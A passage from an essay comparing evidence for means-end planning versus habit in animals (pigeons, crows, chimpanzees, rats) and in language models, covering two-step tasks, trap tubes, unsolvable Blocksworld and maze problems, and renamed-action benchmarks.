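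The false sign comes from the statistics of the task. If the player chooses the wrong rocket, the one that usually goes to the poor planet, the chance of a rare flight followed by a reward is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. After the right choice, it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Rare, rewarded trials therefore come disproportionately from wrong choices, which a learner tends to make when it has no strong preference. The learner is more likely to switch after such a trial because it was already close to switching. Akam and colleagues confirmed that a known correction, which adds to the analysis whether the last choice was right, removes the false sign.

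Their other finding is harder to correct for. A program they call "reward-as-cue" treats the last trial's result as a signal for what to do next, and with practice it learns four rules:

- reward on red: take rocket 1
- reward on blue: take rocket 2
- no reward on red: take rocket 2
- no reward on blue: take rocket 1

This is simply a policy, with even fewer lines than the one that fetched the parcel. It contains nothing about where the rockets go, yet it reproduces the model-based column of the table exactly. An experimenter can still tell it from a planner by checking the effect of trials before the most recent one, which have no influence on this policy's choices but a gradually fading influence on a planner's.

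That check also fails to detect a "latent-state" program. This program assumes that either red or blue is currently the rich planet, updates the probability of each after every trial, and has one fixed response for each case. Its choices depend on many past trials in much the way a planner's do, and it wins about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting both models to the data, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, whereas a person typically plays about 200 trials.

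They do not think most published human results come from such strategies, because people play too few trials to discover the regularity and experimenters usually explain the rockets beforehand. Both points seem right, but neither applies to an animal that has trained for months. They may not apply to well-practiced people either. With extra training, people keep up the apparently model-based pattern even while doing a second task, as one would expect if the planning had become a habit.

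Data from people show that the standard comparison may settle little. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model write and revise hundreds of candidate models of choice, using records from 548 people who had each played 200 trials. They scored models by how well they fitted people held out of this search, with a penalty for complexity, so lower is better. A simple model-free model scored 257.9, and a hybrid that added planning scored 255.2. The best models from the search averaged about 221, whether it had begun from the model-free version or the hybrid. The search could have added planning to the model-free version, so this does not show that people don't plan. But adding planning to the simple model improved the score by less than three points, while changes found in neither textbook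 version improved it by more than thirty.

### What training leaves behind

Jane Wang and colleagues raised a different difficulty in 2018. They used a standard model-free method to train a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity carries over from one trial to the next, on many rounds of a two-step task. Then they froze its connections to stop the training and had it play again. The network still adapted to rewards through its activity alone, and its choices showed the model-based pattern.

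This network could be described as either a latent-state policy or a planner that practice had built, and its pattern of staying and switching fits both descriptions. Wang and colleagues favored something close to the second. Either way, "model-free" describes how the network was trained and doesn't specify what it does when it plays. The same caution applies to any system trained by reward, including a language model. Knowing that training reinforced successful answers isn't enough to conclude that the result is a set of habits.

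### Repairing the task

Akam and colleagues suggest three remedies. An experimenter can keep training short, which yields less data, or look at neural activity, which means no longer relying on behavior alone. The experimenter can also occasionally reverse where each rocket usually goes, which adds a change of route to the task.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task for mice in which the common transition occasionally becomes the rare one. The rule "reward on red, take rocket 1" then works only half the time, because after a reversal rocket 1 usually goes to blue. An animal that learns the current transitions and plans with them can adjust. The simulated task in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* also announces each reversal with a cue, so the player does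 not have to infer it.

Reversals defeat the four-line policy, but not every policy. The animal must now track both which planet is rich and which way the rockets are flying, so there are four possible situations, each with one right rocket. A program that kept a running estimate of the situation and stored one response for each would do well. Akam and colleagues say such a program is harder to learn because neither clue is useful without the other. But it needs only four stored responses, and after enough reversals an animal has had practice in all four situations. Reversals therefore work best as a test early in training, or when they produce a combination the animal has never met.

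According to *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, even modest changes to the task alter what each strategy predicts about staying and switching. The table above therefore applies only to the original task, and an experimenter using a new version has to simulate the rival strategies on it before interpreting the result.

### Language models on maps and rockets

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft tested eight language models, including GPT-4, on route questions in a set of tests called CogEval. Prompts described a building of connected rooms, some with rewards, and sometimes then described a change to the rewards or connections. The models handled some simple layouts, but they also invented connections and went in loops. Those models are several generations out of date, so their failures are of historical interest. Researchers increasingly test models in interactive worlds where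 the model has to discover the layout by acting.

The written format also had a weakness that better models do not fix. If a prompt contains both the old and new connections, the model can read every step as it answers. A rat or a person has to rely on what it learned, and a path swap is meant to reveal how that learning was stored. A closer match would be to train a model on the two phases in separate rounds, then ask about the starting point with neither phase in the prompt.

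Latent learning, the finding that led psychologists to speak of cognitive maps, shows more than habit but doesn't necessarily show looking ahead. Hugh Blodgett reported in 1929 that rats which had wandered through a maze without food improved abruptly once food appeared, and Edward Tolman later argued that they had already been learning the layout. A cached map could explain this improvement, because it can adjust to a change of reward such as the arrival of food. More recently, *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning this way.

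Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, report a parallel in language models. They first trained six models on the models' own answers without checking whether the answers were right, then trained them with rewards for correct ones. The models' average scores on a set of mathematics tests were 0.4 to 3.1 points higher than those of copies rewarded throughout. The unrewarded phase alone raised one Llama model's score from 9.4 to 22.3.

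Xiong and colleagues' models resemble Blodgett's rats in their learning curves. The rats had a maze to learn, and the experimenter used food to find out whether they had learned it. The models' unrewarded phase instead makes them more likely to give the answers they already tended to give, which can help if those tendencies are sound. Nobody then moved a goal or blocked a route, so the result has no bearing on whether the models hold a map or how they would use one.

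The two-step task is also part of a dispute over Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They trained it on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in the two-step task well, including in a version with magic carpets instead of spaceships. When it does the task by itself, its runs show the same spread from model-free to model-based behavior as people's do. Binz and colleagues present it as a step toward a unified theory of cognition.

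Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that a match in behavior is no evidence of a match in mechanism. To show this, they tried to get the same match from five ordinary language models, which they gave a file of information about the task's rewards and asked to predict a person's choices. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Lower is better, and a 50/50 guess scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.51, and the five models scored between 0.54 and 0.58.

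Da Pelo and colleagues' own control undermines this apparent near tie. The file had included the reward on the trial being predicted, which no player knows before choosing. When they removed that information, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, which is close to guessing. The near tie therefore depended on information that the real task does not give, and it does not show that ordinary models can do what Centaur does.

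Their objection still holds despite the failed demonstration, because Centaur is trained to predict people who sometimes plan, so its choices should sometimes look planned whether or not it plans. Replacing the spaceships with carpets doesn't help, since that changes the names but not the routes. Even a path swap would be hard to interpret. People do worse after a path swap than after a reward swap, so Centaur should too if it predicts them well. Its errors would then be evidence about the cached maps of the people it imitates.

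## Recombining known actions: pigeons, boxes and crows

A system that only retrieves plans should be stuck when a goal calls for two actions that it knows but has never used together. David Papineau built an account of means-end reasoning on this idea, describing the ability as "combining different items of causal information to select novel behaviour." The behavior is novel because it has never led to that outcome for the agent or its ancestors. *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* gives the example of a man who may never have put on a particular pair of shoes to get a haircut, but who knows that the barber is in Camden Town and that he can walk there.

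The definition excludes any creature that acts only on links from its perceptions and needs to its actions. Papineau's tree-shaking primate has in a sense stored the fact that shaking brings down apples, but it can use that fact only when it is hungry. Reward can add more links without giving the animal a way to combine them. The robot's fixed list and its six-line policy fail to meet the definition for the same reason.

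Papineau (2001), in *The Evolution of means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think*, claimed that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach some end. He later abandoned this claim. A dog that approaches when it hears a bell was only a partial counterexample, because the dog had approached food and eaten it before, and only the bell was new. He therefore considered "strongly novel" behavior, in which the action has never led to the outcome in any circumstances, and found that rats show this too.

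Papineau's evidence is an experiment with thirsty rats that Heyes and Dickinson cite. The rats had learned while hungry to pull a chain for a sugar solution. Those that had since drunk the solution while thirsty pulled the chain when thirsty, although no rat had ever quenched its thirst by pulling it. Papineau thinks the rats had acquired a desire. Because the solution had relieved their hunger, they came to want it for itself and to pull the chain when they wanted it. Drinking it while thirsty then made thirst arouse the same desire. He calls the result an inference, but one that joins two dispositions and needs no sentence-like thoughts. In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) adds that learning which response produces which outcome is enough to explain such results.

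Recombination is weaker evidence of means-end inference than it first appears, because a new sequence can arise merely from one stored link ending where another begins.

### Pigeons and a toy banana

The classic case of recombination comes from Wolfgang Köhler, who reported in 1917 how chimpanzees tried to get a banana hung out of reach in the corner of a room. A wooden crate stood about 2.5 meters away. All six animals jumped for the banana and failed. One paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate close to the banana, jumped from it and tore the banana down. Köhler took the pause, the sudden start and the smooth performance as signs of insight. But little was known about his chimpanzees' earlier experience with boxes.

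Pigeons do not normally push boxes or climb on them, so an experimenter can control everything they know about both actions. In *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984), Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues gave birds three kinds of training for Köhler's problem.

1. The birds learned to push a small box toward a green spot, which appeared at random places along the wall. Pushing earned nothing when the spot was absent. This took between one and eight weeks for the three birds whose times Epstein and colleagues give.
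2. They learned to climb onto a box that was fixed in place and peck a toy banana hanging over it.
3. They spent time alone with the banana out of reach until they stopped flying and jumping at it.

In the test, the banana hung 41 centimeters above the floor and the box stood elsewhere in the chamber. There was no green spot. The first three birds stretched toward the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then each rather suddenly began pushing the box toward the banana, correcting its direction on the way. Each stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked, all in under two minutes. Other birds had a different training history:

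| Training | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 4 | All solved it; the fourth took 24 minutes, 20 of them under bright filming lights |
| Pushing to the spot, climbing and pecking, but still free to jump | 1 | Jumped and flew for several minutes; solved it after about 7 |
| Climbing and pecking, and pushing with no target | 2 | Pushed the box all over; one happened to stop under the banana after 14 minutes and climbed |
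| Climbing and pecking, no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, no climbing | 2 | Did not climb, even with the box already under the banana |

Epstein and colleagues explain the successes without appealing to planning. At first the banana and the box each prompt their own behavior, and the conflict makes the bird look puzzled. Reaching for the banana soon fades, because it has failed before, and the bird starts pushing the box. Eventually the box ends up under the banana, a sight that has always prompted the bird to climb and peck. They call this process automatic chaining, because each action happens to produce the cue for the next one. The robot with the six-line policy works the same way, since unlocking the door creates the situation in which its policy is to go in.

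The weak point is explaining why birds that had learned to push a box toward a green spot pushed it toward a banana in the test. Epstein and colleagues say the reason was unclear. They found that birds which had learned to push toward the spot but not to peck the banana ignored the banana in the test, and pushed toward it once they had learned to peck it. The banana may have become a target like the spot because pecking it also brought food. But a bird that was planning would show the same pattern, because it would have no reason to move a box toward a banana it did not want to reach.

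So the pigeons' performance meets Köhler's criteria for insight, and Epstein and colleagues never rewarded the birds for pushing the box toward the banana. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, Epstein (1987) put the box behind a door, and a bird that had separately learned to open doors, push, climb and peck quickly combined all four. The extra step does not help distinguish means-end inference from chaining, because opening the door reveals the box, which is the next familiar cue. Chaining therefore explains a longer sequence of this kind as easily as a short one.

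### A box that a pigeon cannot stand on

A bird that pushes the box in order to stand on it should treat a box it can stand on differently from one it can't. Cook and Fowler (2013) tested this in *"Insight" in pigeons* by adding a useless box.

Cook and Fowler first repeated the original experiment with two pigeons. One bird failed its first test. It pushed the box around for twenty minutes, often close to the banana, but never climbed up. They had always rewarded it as soon as the box touched the target, so they seem to have accidentally taught it to keep pushing until food arrived. They then made it wait two seconds for the food and gave it periods in which pushing without a target earned nothing. After six sessions, it solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. The bird had known since before its first test that it could reach the banana from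 a box. The retraining changed when it stopped pushing, as one would expect if the solution depends on one habit giving way to the next.

The main experiment used two blue boxes of the same size. One had a flat top. The other had a funnel sticking up through the middle and blunt metal bumps around the edge, so a pigeon could not stand on it. Two birds learned to push both boxes to a target and were trained to stand on boxes of other colors. In the test, both blue boxes were the same distance from the banana. Chaining predicts that a bird will push either one, since pushing each had earned the same reward. A bird working out how to reach the banana should not push the box it cannot stand on.

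Neither bird did. The first, which had solved the one-box problem in 166 seconds, never solved this one in two tests of about ten minutes. In the first test it moved the useless box 138 centimeters and the flat one 108. The second bird reached the banana in all three of its tests, but indirectly. In the second test it moved the useless box 302 centimeters and the flat one 183 before the flat one ended up in a suitable place. When it had only the flat box, it needed 24 seconds, and 92 percent of its movements of the box reduced the distance to the banana. It could also tell the boxes apart, because when Cook and Fowler later rewarded it only for moving the useless one, it learned to choose that box within a session.

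Two birds are a very small sample, though a third, which hardly touched either box, also failed to solve the problem. A more serious objection is that the birds may not have known that the funnel made a box useless. Being able to tell the boxes apart doesn't mean knowing which one will bear a pigeon, and neither bird had practiced standing on either box. A good planner that didn't know this would push both boxes too. Cook and Fowler reply that the birds had handled the boxes throughout training, and that needing direct experience of standing on them is "partly the point." That reply seems hasty, since a planner also has to get its information from somewhere.

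A better test would first let the birds learn which box they can stand on, while they get the same amount of food from both boxes. A bird could get food for standing on the flat box and for pecking the side of the other. It would then have the information it needs, without the flat box becoming more attractive in itself. If it still pushed both boxes toward the banana, a lack of that information could not explain why.

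Cook and Fowler suggest a further test that could help explain why the bird pushes the box toward the banana. The chamber would contain two places where the bird had earned equal amounts of food, with the banana above only one of them. If the bird pushes the box toward the banana only because food has come from there, it should have trouble choosing between the two places. They also point out that pigeons are not adept at manipulating objects with their beaks or feet, so their failure may be weak evidence about birds that are.

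### Crows that use tools to get tools

New Caledonian crows make and use stick tools in the wild. In 2010 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave seven of them a problem with three stages. A crow had to pull up a short stick that hung from a perch on a string, use it to fetch a long stick from behind bars, and use the long stick to get food from a hole too deep for the short one.

Some of the crows had practiced each of these steps separately, and they combined them on the first trial. The others had used string and sticks only to get food, but they also solved the problem. Taylor and colleagues argued that chaining could not account for this second group, because those birds had never been rewarded for fetching a stick with a stick. They proposed that the crows had learned a general rule, that a tool can bring an object within reach, and had applied it to a new kind of object.

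That rule is more abstract than anything the pigeons needed, but a crow could follow it without looking ahead. Papineau's acquired desires complete the explanation. The crow has used sticks to get food, so it comes to want sticks. When it sees a long stick that it wants and cannot reach, it follows the rule and looks for a tool. It sees a short stick on a string, wants that too, and pulls the string. The crow need not know, as it pulls, that the short stick will lead to the food. In many experiments of this type, the tools also lie close together, so a bird poking around with one may dislodge the other by accident.

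In 2019, Romana Gruber and colleagues addressed much of this by arranging the stages so that a crow at one could not see the next. The crow also had to avoid a decoy, which was either an apparatus holding a tool that could not help solve the problem or a useful tool in an apparatus that did not work. The crows succeeded, and Gruber and colleagues concluded that the crows had kept the hidden tools and apparatuses in mind while planning several moves ahead.

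This is much better evidence than the three-stage problem provides. A crow that simply wants tools has no reason to prefer the useful one, and it can't see the apparatus that should prompt the right choice. Retrieval can now explain the choice only through a remembered cue. If a crow has learned which tool works in which apparatus, remembering the apparatus it has just seen could prompt it to pick the matching tool, much as seeing it would. This requires the crow to remember where things are and to have a stored response for each apparatus that the memory can trigger. Retrieval is harder to defend when several stages are hidden, unless the crow has had enough trials to learn the whole sequence, so the first trial with each new arrangement is stronger evidence than an average over many.

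### Locking the parcel in

Epstein's pigeons show that teaching a robot to unlock doors and carry parcels separately, then locking a parcel in a room, is too easy a test of means-end inference. A robot that only chains learned actions would take the key because it sees it, unlock the door because it is holding the key, enter because the door is open, and pick up the parcel because it is there. The sequence is new, but each step produces the familiar cue for the next.

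A recombination counts as evidence of inference only where familiar cues would lead the system to do something else. One test uses two locked storerooms, with a window in each door and the keys on hooks around the corner. In the unlocking job, the robot has learned which key opens which room, but only while both rooms were empty. In the test, it sees a parcel through one of the windows and goes to fetch a key. The hooks look the same wherever the parcel is, and both keys have earned the same reward, so a robot that chains should pick the right key about half the time. If a robot that infers does so nine times in ten, one correct choice has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Eight correct choices in a row, each with a new pair of rooms and no reward to learn from, give a combined ratio of about 110.

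A robot with acquired desires might still pass. Seeing the parcel in the second room could make it want that room open, and that desire could make it take the second key. It would then be choosing a subgoal because of its goal, and an action because of its effect, which is hard to distinguish from a short means-end inference. Papineau and Heyes, in *Rational or associative?*, argue that the usual division between associative and rational explanations is unclear and distracts from the question of which abilities each animal has.

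The two can still behave differently when steps interfere with each other. Suppose the robot has also learned, in a third job, to lock doors, and its new task is to have the parcel in the hall and the storeroom locked. The door is already locked, so the robot has to undo that half of the goal to achieve the other. A robot that acts on one goal at a time may unlock the door, then lock it again before going in, because the task requires a locked door. A robot that works out the whole sequence will leave the door unlocked until the parcel is out.

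## Rejecting means that fail: the trap tube and impossible tasks

The locked-parcel tests always left the robot some way to succeed. Suppose instead that the only key on the hook plainly does not fit the storeroom lock. The robot with the six-line policy still takes the key, because that is its default when no other line applies, and then tries to unlock the door with it. If this robot also learned from reward, its cached value for taking the key would fall with each failure until it stopped taking it. A robot that works backward from the parcel reaches *unlock door*, which requires a key that fits, and leaves the key on the hook because none of its five actions can make a key fit.

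Both robots may end up ignoring the key, but only the second does so before trying it. A system can learn to give up after failure from reward alone, so the sign of inference is refusing a familiar means the first time it can't work. The familiar cue is still there, and a system that acts on cues should respond to it. Retrieval can still explain a refusal if the system has a stored entry for the bad case, such as "ignore bent keys."

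### A tube with a hole in it

The best-known animal version is the trap tube, a horizontal tube with a hole partway along and a small container under the hole. A piece of food lies inside, to one side of the hole. The animal pushes the food out with a stick, or in some versions pulls it, and loses the food if it reaches the hole.

In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave 140 trap-tube trials to each of four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. Three stayed at chance, while the fourth, Rb, got the food on 95 percent of its last 60 trials. Because the hole was in the middle of the tube, Rb could succeed by always putting the stick into the end farther from the food. To check for that rule, Visalberghi and Limongelli moved the hole toward one end and placed the food so that the shorter way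 out crossed the hole. Rb then succeeded on only 20 percent of trials. Choosing at random would have worked about half the time, so Rb was following a rule that was wrong for this tube.

Chimpanzees did somewhat better. *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995) reports that two of the five tested learned to avoid the trap. With the hole off-center, one made a single mistake and the other made three in thirty trials. Limongelli and colleagues took this to rule out the distance rule and to favor an understanding of cause and effect. But the first chimpanzee's one mistake came on its first attempt, where the distance rule predicts a mistake, and both animals could have learned a new rule soon afterward. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* mentions one possible rule, which is to push the food away from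 the trap.

Daniel Povinelli described a different check in *Folk Physics for Apes* (2000). He turned the tube over, so the trap stuck up from the top and could not catch anything. Only one of his four chimpanzees, Megan, had learned to avoid the working trap. With the trap inverted, she still put the stick into the end farther from the food on 39 of 40 trials. An animal that avoided the working trap because food falls into it would have no reason to avoid the inverted one. Povinelli concluded that Megan had learned which end to use without understanding how the trap worked.

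### People and the harmless trap

In 2005 three psychologists in California had ten students use a stick to push a chocolate out of a trap tube in fifteen different arrangements. All the students avoided the trap whenever there was a working one on only one side. When the traps were inverted and the chocolate lay nearer one end, they put the stick into the end farther from the chocolate on 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had.

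The students were taking the short way out. They did the same on 16 of 20 trials in a tube with no trap, and when the chocolate lay in the middle of a tube with inverted traps, they chose each direction on ten trials. In Povinelli's tube the food was always nearer one end, and the short way out also avoided the trap, so nobody could tell from Megan's choices whether she cared about the distance or the trap.

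In a related problem, the trap table, the animal chooses between two rakes, one of which drags food toward a hole in the table. The psychologists showed 19 other students drawings in which the hole was out of the food's path. Fifteen chose the rake on the side without a hole in one drawing, and sixteen did in the other. Most said this made losing the food less likely. Povinelli's chimpanzees had shown no reliable preference on such tables, so they would have outperformed the students if the standard were indifference to a harmless hole. But only one of his six chimpanzees had reliably avoided the hole when it mattered, so the chimpanzees may have been indifferent to harmless holes because they paid no attention to holes at all.

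The human results make the inverted tube much weaker evidence against inference. People who understood the trap produced Megan's pattern 90 percent of the time, so her pattern is nearly as likely if she understood as if she didn't. An animal also loses nothing by avoiding a harmless trap. In a sounder test, an animal that kept to a rule of avoiding the trap would lose food. For instance, a larger piece of food could be placed where the animal can get it only by moving it past the inverted trap.

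### Two traps at once

Another way to deal with distance is to start the food between two traps, only one of which can hold it. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus*, Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006) gave such a tube to eight rooks, birds that do not use tools in the wild. Seven learned to solve it and kept succeeding when the traps looked different. Only one of the seven, a female, solved two further tubes that had no single visual feature in common to mark the correct side. Seed and colleagues call her result suggestive and say she may have abstracted a rule instead of understanding the forces involved.

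In experiments reviewed in *Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020), New Caledonian crows went further. Three of six learned to pull food out of a tube while avoiding a trap, and they still succeeded after the experimenters removed irrelevant features such as a blue rim around the hole. When the tube was upside down, which made the trap harmless, they showed no significant preference for either end. Inattention can't explain this, because they had been avoiding the working trap. They then solved a trap table, which looks quite different. All eight crows with no experience of the tube failed the table, so crows do not avoid holes by nature.

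But the three crows failed on a tube with two holes, one that had a base that caught the food and one that didn't. Taylor takes this to mean that they had learned how food behaves near a hole but had not inferred the unobservable cause, gravity.

This is a stricter standard than means-end inference requires. A crow could work out what to do from the information that food pulled over a hole is lost, without any idea why. But inference from that information and the one-line policy "pull the food away from a hole in the surface under it" both predict all of these results, including the indifference to the inverted trap and the failure with two holes. The transfers are therefore good evidence of what the crows had learned, but much weaker evidence of whether they worked anything out from it.

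Povinelli (2020), in *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?*, is pessimistic about the whole field for a related reason. He argues that higher-order thoughts depend on first-order perceptual representations of objects and events. If so, any animal that reasons about gravity also perceives the hole, and an experimenter has to show that perceiving the hole was not enough to explain the animal's behavior.

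In *Space or physics?* (2014), children from about two and a half years old could solve a trap box when they could see how it worked. When a cover hid the mechanism and left only spatial cues to the right side, children up to four and a half failed, and six-and-a-half-year-olds did worse than with the open box. A child who had only learned where the food comes out should have done equally well with both. The children were therefore not just recalling positions, though they may still have been recalling rules about visible holes.

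Taylor also describes a test closer to the robot's useless key. Crows first learned to trigger a platform by pushing it with their beaks. The experimenters then moved the platform out of reach and supplied heavy objects, which would trigger it when dropped, and light ones, which would not. The crows that solved the task showed no preference for the heavy objects. They had only ever used their beaks on the platform and may not have known that weight mattered, so this may not be a failure to reject useless means. Cook and Fowler's pigeons may also have lacked information about the box with the funnel. Animals do considerably better on the trap tube when they can pull the food toward them instead of pushing it away, so the form of the task matters too.

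### Problems with no solution

An animal that rejects one end of the tube can use the other. To reject a goal as impossible, a system has to rule out every route to it. If s₀ is the starting state, an exhaustive method builds up the set of reachable states step by step:

R₀ = {s₀}, and Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ together with every state that one action can reach from a state in Rₖ.

When the set stops growing and contains no state in which the goal holds, no plan exists. A computer can check this quickly in Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks, because five blocks can be arranged in only 501 ways.

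In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a requirement to the goal, then gave them to o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. The model identified 27 percent as unsolvable, returned an empty plan for 19 percent, and gave a full, necessarily wrong plan for the other 54 percent. Earlier models had almost never called any problem impossible. On solvable problems, o1-preview succeeded 97.8 percent of the time.

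Adding a requirement to the goal is not the best way to test for inference. If the goal asks for one block to sit directly on two others in a single stack, the model can reject it with a stored rule that no block can do that, without considering any action. It is better to leave the goal alone and remove the means. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, did this with mazes, by placing an obstacle at a junction that every route to the exit passed through. These were the results on their harder mazes:

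| Model | Open mazes solved | Blocked mazes recognized |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 86% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 80% |

The leading models of late 2025 could thus both solve open mazes and recognize blocked ones. The model in the last row called 80 percent of the blocked mazes impossible but couldn't solve a single open one, so it had no basis for those judgments and may call most mazes impossible, open or not. The ability to recognize impossible tasks also varies with the subject. Gemini 3 noticed the contradiction in only 21 percent of competition mathematics problems that had one built in, although it solved 95 percent of the sound problems.

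*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much lower figure. Ten of its fifty tasks were impossible. In one, the experimenters had removed the only truck in the city where a package had to go. The systems recognized the impossibility in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9 percent. The experimenters chose versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 because these models had not been trained for long reasoning, so the figure does not describe the leading models of 2026.

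When those older models had to produce a whole plan at once, they correctly refused 22 times, and 13 of those refusals came from a single task in which a robot's grippers could never pick up a ball. The first useful action in that task is impossible, whereas a plan in the truck problem can run for many steps before it needs the truck, so a model has to look ahead to see the difficulty.

In tasks with many tools, it can be hard to make sure that no route to the goal remains. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a method that identifies the tools a task requires and hides them. Hiding any other tool may only make the task harder, since an agent might find a substitute, and a refusal would then be a mistake.

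### Invalid moves and loops

A solvable problem also contains many means that would fail, because most actions are impossible at most moments. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) found in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* that, on average, only the first 2.65 actions of a language model's plan could be carried out, while a conventional planner's solutions to the same problems averaged 8.4 actions.

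*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) examines such errors in the 8-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three board. Only a tile directly beside the space can slide into it. Four models tried to put the tiles in order on 50 random boards without using tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 percent at the first attempt when its prompt included worked examples of a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with one kind of prompt and none with the other two, and most of its failures were due to invalid moves.

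One of Schepanowski and Ling's examples shows that an invalid move can prove little. The model listed eighteen moves, of which the first seven were legal, but the eighth tried to slide tile 1 diagonally into the space. Given another attempt from that position, with a hint that the best solution took twelve moves, the model moved tile 6 and then repeated the remaining eleven moves from its first list, which solved the puzzle. The original plan had been correct except for one missing move. A system that ignored the rules, or that had fetched a plan for some other board, seems unlikely to have come so close. The error looks more like a slip in tracking the board or in writing down the answer.

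Schepanowski and Ling then removed the need to check the rules by giving the model a list of valid moves at each turn, along with the current board and its own last move. The model had to choose one move from the list. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every trial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92 percent of them. GPT-5-mini usually kept making moves without a clear direction until it reached the fifty-move limit.

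The loops are better evidence against inference than the invalid moves are. A system that worked out a shortest solution at every turn would get one move closer each time, so it could never return to an earlier board. These models evidently weren't doing that. But they had to answer one move at a time, and GPT-5-Thinking had solved some of the same puzzles when it could write out the whole solution. The loops are evidence about how it chose moves one at a time, but they don't settle how it found its complete solutions.

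All four models are now old, and poor results on the 8-puzzle do not extend to every planning problem. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), language models have produced plans with no invalid steps for Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and valid plans in such tests have been as long as 1,194 steps.

### False plans and false refusals

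A model that gives a plan for an impossible problem may have retrieved one that used to work. Or it may have looked for a plan, failed to find one, and answered anyway. People do this too. In the 2005 experiment, one tube had a working trap on each side of the chocolate. All ten students pushed the chocolate into a trap, although the experimenter had told them that some problems had no solution. They had been instructed to push, and they risked losing only a chocolate.

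Language models have a similar reason to answer, since their training usually rewards answers. Peng and colleagues retrained the small Qwen3-4B model with a reward for correctly calling a problem unsolvable and a penalty for wrongly doing so. Across all their puzzles and mathematics problems, the model's recognition of impossible problems rose from 38.8 to 87.5 percent, and its success on solvable ones rose from 43.4 to 69.4 percent. The model did not learn to recognize impossible problems when the training set contained none. Some of the earlier false plans may reflect a habit of always answering, although the retraining could also have taught the model new cues.

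The content of a false plan is more informative than the fact that the model gave one. If a model sends a package by a truck that the experimenter has removed, and every other step matches its plan for the original problem, retrieval is the better explanation. If the plan avoids the missing truck but fails at another step, the model has at least taken the removal into account.

A false refusal, in which a model calls a solvable problem impossible, shows that the model does not exhaust every route before refusing. Its refusals must rest on something less, such as a search that stopped early or a feature that impossible problems often have. A search that stopped early would still be a kind of inference. False refusals also make correct ones less informative. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the Blocksworld names with random strings, o1-preview refused 16 percent of the impossible problems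 and 11.5 percent of the solvable ones. The ratio is about 1.4, so an observer who began at even odds should be only 58 percent confident that a problem it refused was impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' older models rarely refused, but they were nearly always right when they did. They refused just one solvable task in 1,440 attempts, which gives a ratio of about 128.

The absence of refusals is less informative. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave a model solvable problems, changing more and more of the names. The share of its plans that were valid fell from 67.5 to 40 percent, but it never refused. Scoring can go wrong in the other direction if an experimenter unknowingly sets an impossible problem, as has happened with river-crossing puzzles.

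In a fair test of the robot, the experimenter would hang up the useless key on every trial and leave the side door to the storeroom open on half of them. A robot that has learned to give up whenever it sees a useless key will give up on every trial, while one that works out its routes will give up only when the side door is shut.

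## Renamed actions: Blocksworld with its meaning removed

Anyone who reads the names "take key" and "unlock door" can guess which comes first without checking the preconditions. A language model trained on many stories about keys and doors could therefore write a correct plan for the parcel while ignoring the table of actions. Researchers remove this help by replacing meaningful names with arbitrary ones, which is called obfuscation. The standard example is Blocksworld.

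### One problem in two vocabularies

Blocksworld consists of a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. A block is clear if the hand can take it or put another block on it. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists a common set of replacement names. "On the table" becomes "planet," "clear" becomes "province," "hand empty" becomes "harmony," "holding" becomes "pain," and "x is on y" becomes "x craves y." The four actions then look like this:

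| Ordinary name | New name | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | Attack x | Planet x, province x, harmony | Pain x | Planet x, province x, harmony |
| Put down x | Succumb x | Pain x | Planet x, province x, harmony | Pain x |
| Stack x on y | Overcome x from y | Pain x, province y | x craves y, province x, harmony | Pain x, province y |
| Unstack x from y | Feast x from y | x craves y, province x, harmony | Pain x, province y | x craves y, province x, harmony |

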